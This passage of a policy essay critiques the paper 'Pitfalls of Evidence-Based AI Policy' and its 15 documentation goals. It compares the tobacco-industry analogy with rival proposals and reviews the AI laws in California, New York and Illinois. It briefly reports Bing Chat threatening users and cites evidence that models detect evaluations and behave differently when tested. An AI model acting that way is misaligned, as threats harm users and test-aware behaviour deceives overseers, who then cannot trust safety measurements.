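"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" applies the same distinction to thresholds based on the cost of a model or the computing power used to train it. Newsom objected to such a threshold, and the paper agrees that size can be a poor guide to risk. A badly placed threshold for a ban could do real damage. But the paper argues that a badly placed threshold for registering models with the government would only create some unnecessary paperwork, which it considers "practically negligible" next to the risks from AI. This argument does not address Newsom's worry that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public "a false sense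 of security" while smaller ones become dangerous.

SB 1047 contained both kinds of rule. Reason, a libertarian magazine, described a version that required incident reports within 72 hours and yearly outside audits from 2028, alongside the duties that critics found too restrictive. In a letter of 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made nearly the same distinction as Casper and colleagues later did. Lofgren and Eshoo saw no "evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law", but they supported its whistleblower protections and welcomed its public reporting requirements, which they thought would make AI's "true risks" clearer. They were closer to the paper's position than its short quotation from the earlier letter suggests. They still opposed the bill as a whole, and Newsom's veto stopped the reporting rules along with the rest.

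### Fifteen goals for producing evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals. One is a government institute to research risks and evaluate AI systems. Nine concern what developers of frontier systems, the most advanced ones, would have to document:

- a registration with the government
- the system's intended uses and basic facts such as its scale
- an internal risk assessment
- a risk assessment by an independent third party
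- a plan for reducing risks to society
- monitoring of the system after release
- security measures
- computing resources
- procedures for shutting the system down

Two more goals are meant to stop developers from treating this as a formality. Under one, authorities would see the documents in full and the public would see redacted versions. Under the other, courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of other developers. The remaining goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection and incentives for whistleblowers, and prompt reports of substantial incidents.

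Registration is very important because it would cover even systems a company uses only internally, which outsiders might otherwise not know exist. Independent assessors would have to report their methods and how much access they had, so readers could tell a thorough examination from a brief one. Incident reports would directly address the Bing Chat problem.

Casper and colleagues describe all 15 goals as "fully risk-agnostic", meaning that a government can adopt them without first deciding which risks are real. This is a little too strong, because whoever writes a risk assessment has to choose which risks to look for, and the government has to decide whether that choice was adequate.

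They then checked how far seven governments had got by February 2025. Counting the entries in their table gives these totals:

| | In place | Partly in place | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

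The United States had met only one goal, by setting up its AI Safety Institute, and Casper and colleagues thought the institute might close because President Trump had just revoked the Biden order on AI. Under the same order, the Commerce Department had proposed partial versions of two other goals, registration and reporting on computing power. No government let courts compare developers' documents. The totals give every goal equal weight and don't measure enforcement. American states have passed relevant laws since.

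### Documents that courts can obtain

During the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over relevant internal documents. This gives companies a reason not to write dangers down, because having no record may protect them in court even though it doesn't make their customers any safer. Casper and colleagues quote advice from the legal website FindLaw that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a design flaw may later implicate the company. As an example of internal documents hurting a company in court, they cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 case in which a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank.

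If the law requires a risk assessment, developers can no longer stay safe by saying nothing. A developer that leaves out the assessment breaks the law, and one that writes a poor assessment may have to explain in court why a competitor's was better. A developer that records a serious danger and does nothing about it has created evidence against itself. Casper and colleagues expect developers to respond by taking more care, and perhaps by competing to have the best practices. They call this the "7D effect", after the Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds.

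The account of the incentives is convincing up to a point, but developers could also respond by having lawyers write every assessment in the same cautious language. A court could not then fault one developer's assessment by pointing to a better one. Independent assessments should make such uniformity harder, so they probably matter more to the scheme than the internal assessments do.

### The paper's tobacco history

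Casper and colleagues use tobacco to show that industries have called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. Their main source is *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how industry interests cast doubt on the science of tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" connects tobacco companies to technology companies by citing *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), in which Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare Big Tech's influence on AI research with Big Tobacco's on public health research. Alluding to NeurIPS 2019, the Abdallas asked readers to imagine a huge health policy conference discussing tobacco, with tobacco companies paying for much of the event and many of the speakers. They also found that a large majority of computer science academics had at some point worked for large technology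 companies or received their money. Such ties are less suspicious than a health researcher's ties to a cigarette company, since a computer scientist has many reasons unrelated to regulation to work for a software company.

The paper ends by quoting S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, who helped run its campaign of denial and later broke with the company. Green called the demand for scientific proof "usually the first reaction of the guilty" and said decisions should rest on what is reasonable in the circumstances. His remark is valuable as an insider's view of one industry, but it is a poor general test of guilt because innocent people ask for proof too. Newsom and Lofgren had also asked for evidence, which is a lower standard than proof.

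Casper and colleagues cite neither Ong and Glantz nor the Philip Morris campaign, whose memos would have given them direct evidence of motive. Better data could not have met the threshold of 2, which suggests asking anyone who wants more evidence about AI what finding would be enough. Casado leaves that question open. Lawsuits brought most of the memos to light, which supports the paper's argument about documents.

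Casper and colleagues rely more on a quiz, in which the reader guesses which of three quotations, with their subjects blacked out, is about AI. The first is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The second is from Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third is from the letter by Lofgren and colleagues, who allowed that the risks might justify a precaution but added that "current evidence suggests otherwise".

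Casper and colleagues took two of their three similar-sounding quotations from debates in which the doubters turned out to be wrong. But people who are right to oppose a measure use the same words. When a 1998 paper suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, British health officials rightly kept recommending the vaccine because the evidence did not support the link. The wording would be a warning sign only if people who turn out to be wrong used it more often, and three hand-picked quotations can't show that.

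The wording also doesn't reveal a motive. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* noted that the members' arguments appeared to echo those of large technology companies and venture capitalists, but people can agree with a company without working for it. Casado did have a financial interest, but he disclosed it, whereas Philip Morris hid its role in TASSC. According to Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, he said at a conference, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?"

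The blacked-out words also change how the AI quotation reads. In Lofgren's letter of 7 August, which has nearly the same sentences, "this precaution" refers to the bill's treatment of open-source models, which other people can download and modify, and not to the whole bill. As evidence, Lofgren cited a federal report from the previous month that advised the government to monitor such models but not restrict them for the time being. Lofgren was relying on a particular assessment of the risk, and its advice to keep monitoring is close to what Casper and colleagues want.

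### Burden and the slippery slope

Casper and colleagues answer two objections. One is that 15 sets of requirements would burden developers too much. They reply that documentation is far less burdensome than substantive regulation, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding practices, such as risk assessments.

This is a good answer for the largest companies. A law would still add something, because a company can drop a voluntary commitment or publish only the flattering parts. The answer is less persuasive for smaller developers and universities, which have made no such commitments and have fewer staff to do the work. A high cost threshold would exempt most of them, but Lofgren and Eshoo worried that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms could influence the regulators. Casper and colleagues also do not estimate what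 the 15 goals would cost, so their claim that the burden is light rests mainly on the comparison with stricter rules.

The other objection is that process rules would lead to substantive regulation or to lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but say it would happen only because the new information had persuaded policymakers to act. They think it would be strange to protect a democratic society "from its own access to information". This is a strong reply to people who fear new legislation, because anyone who wants policy to be based on evidence can hardly object to gathering evidence on the grounds that it might lead to new laws.

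It works less well for lawsuits. Casper and colleagues' own account of the 7D effect depends on documents making developers easier to sue, and one of the 15 goals gives courts a new power to compare those documents. A developer could therefore face more liability as soon as the process rules took effect, even if no policymaker had been persuaded of anything. That may well be desirable, but it is a direct cost of the proposal, and they should have counted it when they called the burden light.

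## Replies to the paper, and the AI laws passed since

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) appeared five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In it, 17 researchers called for strong evidence before any "highly committal" policy and warned that a law passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. Casper and colleagues criticise this article more directly than any other.

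The two groups disagree less than the criticism suggests. Bommasani and colleagues did not define "highly committal", but if they meant costly limits on what developers may do, Casper and colleagues also accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone such limits. The groups disagreed about what to do in the meantime. In their 2024 article, Bommasani and colleagues favoured more transparency and suggested a registry of capable models and reports of harmful incidents. But they left many details to further study, including which models to cover and how much developers should disclose. Casper and colleagues want governments to impose such requirements now.

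Critics call the article's four milestones too vague, which is fair for the first three: a taxonomy of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, and a taxonomy of possible policies. Casper and colleagues point out that a database called the AI Risk Repository arguably met the first before the article came out. The fourth, a "blueprint" matching policies to conditions, is a better idea because it would list particular capabilities or demonstrated harms and how governments should respond to each. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous could still agree on that list, but the article did not fill in any of it.

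### The undisclosed business ties

Five of the article's 17 authors had business ties, but it gave only their academic affiliations. Casper and colleagues, who call the ties "conveniently hidden", say that Joelle Pineau was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and that Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded companies that AI regulation might affect. In October 2024 the group added a note that several authors had other affiliations, but did not say which.

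The authors should have disclosed their ties. An argument can be sound whoever pays the person making it, but few officials can check a technical argument themselves, and Barnes and Bero's study of tobacco reviews shows how informative an author's affiliation can be. Still, leaving a well-known job out of a byline is much less serious than preparing a false denial for reporters, as Philip Morris did. The ties also don't explain the article's contents well, because a company trying to avoid scrutiny would welcome the high standard of proof but not the registry or the incident reports.

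*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined whether industry shapes the evidence that officials see. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that companies use comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information.

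This counts against the simplest version of the tobacco comparison. But the study covers only one channel, leaves out reports attached to comments, and measures what commenters cited rather than whether they persuaded anyone. A company that withheld its findings about risk, the behaviour that most worries Casper and colleagues, would also cite less evidence.

### How far the two sides have converged

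In July 2025 all 17 authors and three others published a new paper in *Science*. This time they listed many of their commercial ties, including those of Li, Liang and Stoica. Rishi Bommasani, the lead author, explained the group's position in *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview published by Stanford HAI, the university's AI policy institute. He acknowledged that people had used the desire for evidence "to stymie governance", and said policymakers should speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it would not paralyse them.

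That is very close to the central claim of "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy", but the proposals differ in some ways. Casper and colleagues would require developers to commission independent risk assessments, whereas Bommasani spoke of giving companies incentives to let outsiders test their models and publish the results. His group also puts more weight on forming a scientific consensus and on "safe harbors", which would protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. It does not propose letting courts compare developers' documents.

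The three additional authors had all worked on a report that Newsom requested when he vetoed SB 1047. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended disclosure requirements, whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but did not endorse any bill. They cited Casper and colleagues in support of "evidence-generating" policy, although that paper, published within the previous four months, had criticised them.

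The California report also uses tobacco history, but it covers smoking rather than secondhand smoke. By the 1950s researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. Companies whose own research had confirmed the harm still paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. When Congress required a warning on cigarette packs, the industry lobbied to keep it to a single line. It also fought a South Dakota bill that would have added a skull and crossbones. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that companies should have to disclose what they know about risks, and that outsiders should verify it, because the tobacco industry distorted even public evidence.

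Their account includes a 1954 American Cancer Society study, which found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate, a relative risk of 1.52. Under Philip Morris's later proposal to disregard relative risks below 2, officials would also have had to ignore that result, although smokers' relative risk of lung cancer was far above 2.

Bommasani and colleagues say they are not attributing the tobacco companies' motives to AI companies. That caution is appropriate, because a few cases chosen for their lessons cannot show how often early warnings prove right. Their examples include fossil fuels and internet security, where the warnings were right, but a fairer sample would also include some false alarms.

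### What disclosure costs and reveals

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) recall that after scientists announced a cell with a synthetic genome in 2010, commentators feared that amateurs would soon engineer deadly viruses. A later study found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. Guha and colleagues wrote before "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" appeared, but they challenge its assumption that process rules are cheap and informative.

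They argue that disclosure works best when people can understand it, act on it and verify it. Food labels are often hard to verify. Casper and colleagues use nutrition facts as their example of process regulation, but federal agencies had stopped randomly checking food labels by the 1990s. In 1994 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

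Listing a government's AI systems can be hard, even in good faith. A team of about 30 Stanford students needed more than a year to inventory the federal government's uses of AI. When a 2020 executive order told agencies to publish their own inventories, at most half of the agencies known to use AI did so. Customs and Border Protection initially refused to classify its facial scanning as AI. In New York City, officials worried that a similar effort would cover "every calculator and Excel document".

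These examples make the 15 goals look harder to meet than they are. Hundreds of agencies with different definitions of AI are much harder to survey than a handful of companies training the most expensive models. The goals also include ways of checking what companies write, such as independent assessments and rewards for whistleblowers. Guha and colleagues themselves expect the public to learn a good deal about AI's relative harms from reports of harmful incidents.

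Their objection about cost is harder to dismiss. Agencies need expert staff to know what to ask for, and more staff to find omissions. Disclosed details could help attackers or competitors. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the article, adds that licensing could burden smaller organisations and concentrate the market, and that many of these concerns also apply to registration, disclosure and auditing. Casper and colleagues do not budget for the government's side of the work. Without enough people to check the documents, their scheme could end up like the food labels.

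### Marginal risk and the threshold of 2

Many critics of AI regulation accept disclosure rules but oppose more burdensome ones based on speculative dangers. In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. They also wanted governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal. That supports process rules but doesn't settle how much evidence would justify stricter ones.

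The usual answer is to look at marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with older tools. In 2023, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent an hour with chatbots and got the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, with advice on making them. Guha and colleagues then browsed Wikipedia and found substantially similar pointers. If a determined person could have learned as much from Wikipedia, restricting chatbots would do little to prevent an attack.

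Marginal risk is the difference between two risks, while Philip Morris's threshold applied to their ratio. Suppose that without AI there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that would kill a million people, and that AI raises the chance to 1.2%. The relative risk is 1.2, so an official applying the threshold of 2 would disregard it. But the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points, or an average of 2,000 additional deaths a year. EPA's estimate of 3,000 annual lung cancer deaths from secondhand smoke was also an estimate of marginal risk, so an official who used this standard in 1993 would have had grounds to act.

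The standard could still delay regulation indefinitely if each new AI model is compared only with the one before it. Suppose each model makes an attack 10% more likely than its predecessor did. After ten releases, an attack is 2.6 times as likely as it was originally, though no single release added much. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing AI with earlier technologies such as search engines. But Casado's baseline, "existing computer systems", could include AI models already on the market.

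The other way is never to say how much marginal risk is enough, or what evidence would demonstrate it. Researchers can't run a controlled trial that gives a chatbot to some terrorists and not others, so they rely on substitutes, such as tests of what a model knows, and a critic can always ask for a better substitute.

Soon after the 2024 article came out, Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, compared the article's blueprint to "if-then commitments", under which a developer promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. It challenged people who call for evidence-based policy to say in advance what would trigger regulation, and suggested that those who refuse may not want any. That suspicion is too broad, since a good trigger is hard to choose and an honest sceptic may not know where to set it. But the challenge is a good test, because it does not require guessing at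 motives.

Some AI companies have partly met it. Google DeepMind set a critical level for models that could cut the cost of serious cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more, with a lower level as an early warning. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the lower level in 2025. A model can reach the tenfold threshold as its capabilities improve, whereas no study could have raised a true relative risk of 1.2 to the threshold of 2. Anthropic went further in May 2025, when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without waiting for proof of danger, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

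The evidence had also changed by then. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues describe a test on which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The comparison between a 2023 chatbot and Wikipedia is weak evidence about such models. Lofgren's 2024 letter claimed that there was little scientific evidence of such dangers, and that claim was out of date within a year, though none of this proves that AI has raised the number of attacks.

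Better testing may not be enough. Bommasani and colleagues also cite evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them. If a model behaves differently during a test, the measured risk could be too low, which is a reason to want reports from after release as well.

### Executives who warn about their own products

Most of this evidence came from the companies themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the tobacco comparison, because cigarette makers hid their research, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published theirs. People who commented on a draft of the California report made the same objection, pointing to the companies' safety frameworks and published test results.

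Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, accepts that this limits the analogy but otherwise supports Casper and colleagues' case. In what she calls a cynical interpretation, AI leaders who stress the dangers and the difficulty of dealing with them may be presenting themselves as the only people who can solve the problem. Regulators would then rely on the companies for guidance, giving the industry more control over its own oversight.

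That motive is possible, but warnings alone are poor evidence for it, since a sincere executive would give the same warnings. A company's attitude to binding rules is more informative than its warnings or voluntary promises. Transformer cites reports that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests despite its voluntary promises. A company that believes its warnings should be willing to let outsiders check its work and to accept penalties for breaking its commitments.

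### The state laws

Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the earlier bill. It has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not retaliate against whistleblowers. Only the state attorney general can sue to enforce the law's penalties.

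When Bommasani and colleagues finished the California report, New York and Illinois were still considering bills with similar aims. Both states have since passed laws that take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York had opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

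Together these laws cover many of the 15 goals, including published plans for reducing risk, incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside assessment. They only partly meet the registration goal, because New York registers developers, while Casper and colleagues wanted governments to register each frontier system. California left out their proposal to let courts compare developers' documents.

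SB 53 is also not "risk-agnostic", because it concentrates on catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. Bing Chat's threats to its users would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident. The legislature had to decide which dangers to ask about before it had the evidence the law is supposed to produce.

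The laws have so far produced little information about whether such evidence is useful. California's incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public will see only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. New York's and Illinois's requirements have not taken effect. It will take several years of reports and audits to learn whether these disclosures reveal dangers that companies would otherwise not have disclosed, and whether officials act on them.

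A federal law could change these arrangements before then. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

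A high standard for blocking a model is compatible with what Casper and colleagues say about substantive regulation. Unlike the threshold of 2, it could also be met with evidence. But "imminent" is demanding, because a test can show that a model would help someone make a weapon without showing that anyone is about to use it that way. The government would also depend on evidence from evaluators whose competence no licensing body had checked.

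The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. Bommasani and colleagues describe, in their history of tobacco regulation, how weaker federal rules pre-empted more assertive state ones. If Congress did the same to the new AI laws, those laws could stop producing evidence before anyone could judge it.
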